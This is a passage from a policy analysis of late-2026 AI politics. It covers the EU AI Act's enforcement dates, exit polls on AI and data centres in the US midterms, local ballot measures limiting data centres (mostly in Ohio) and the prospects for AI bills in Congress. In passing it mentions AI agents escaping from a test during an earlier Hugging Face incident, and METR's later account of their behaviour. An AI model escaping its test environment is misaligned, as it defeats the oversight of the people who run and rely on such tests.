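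The EU had less need of a new law, because its rules for general-purpose models were already in force. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to begin enforcing those rules on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. Because the date was already set, it is not evidence of how the EU reacted to the incidents. Amendments postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses still took effect on 27 July, after the attack.

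### What the midterm voters opposed

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

The poll is hard to interpret because it combined two subjects, so someone worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone worried about human extinction. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin break the 56% down into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major", but they describe the question as about data centres alone.

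Another post-election poll seems to contradict this one. At the event Mills reports on, Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI was the lowest-ranked reason for people's votes, at 1%. The two results are compatible if the exit poll let people rate several factors as major while Buchanan's poll made them choose. The 1% fits pre-election polls, in which few voters put AI among their top issues.

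The local votes are better evidence of what people wanted, because people voted on specific written proposals. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres and favoured limiting development in 40. They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

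WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes the Ohio measures. Trenton banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, with 80% in favour. Grove City will hold a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry set noise requirements and made developers post a bond to back their promises about jobs and tax revenue. In Urbana, voters also removed the mayor.

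These rules concern power, land, water and noise. Trenton's limit applies whether or not a data centre's models are dangerous, so a small data centre running a dangerous model would be legal. Voters had similar concerns. People in several Ohio communities told WVXU that rising electricity bills were already forcing hard choices. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

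Wider worries about AI probably played some part, and Persily thinks they influenced how people saw data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for voters' fear of being replaced at work. None of these people mentioned agents escaping from a test.

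Unlike the hacking incidents, data centres were visible, and people could act against them. A voter in Trenton could vote to ban the next one. More than half of the measures came from citizens rather than officials. Supporters had a real case, since a study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, but that case did not persuade many voters.

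Congress responded quickly to the complaint about electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. No bill on frontier models had got that far. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and other senators had introduced the electricity bill in September, so once again a proposal was ready.

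### Congress in early December

When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over at least four Republicans there. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach those totals.

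Democrats also have to agree among themselves. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should replace state rules. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants such a committee, but some incoming committee leaders in the House have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own authority. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to expand incident reports and to override only state laws that are less strict, but her Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes.

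The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. It plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. If this works, legislators could have an agreed account of the next incident while the public is still paying attention. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's account of the agents' behaviour did not come until late August.

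The AI-related limits most likely to pass in December were on chip exports to China. In November, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal strengthened a bipartisan push to add the limits to the annual defence bill, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. Legislators had already drafted the limits, and Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the limits faced less resistance than a new AI safety law would.
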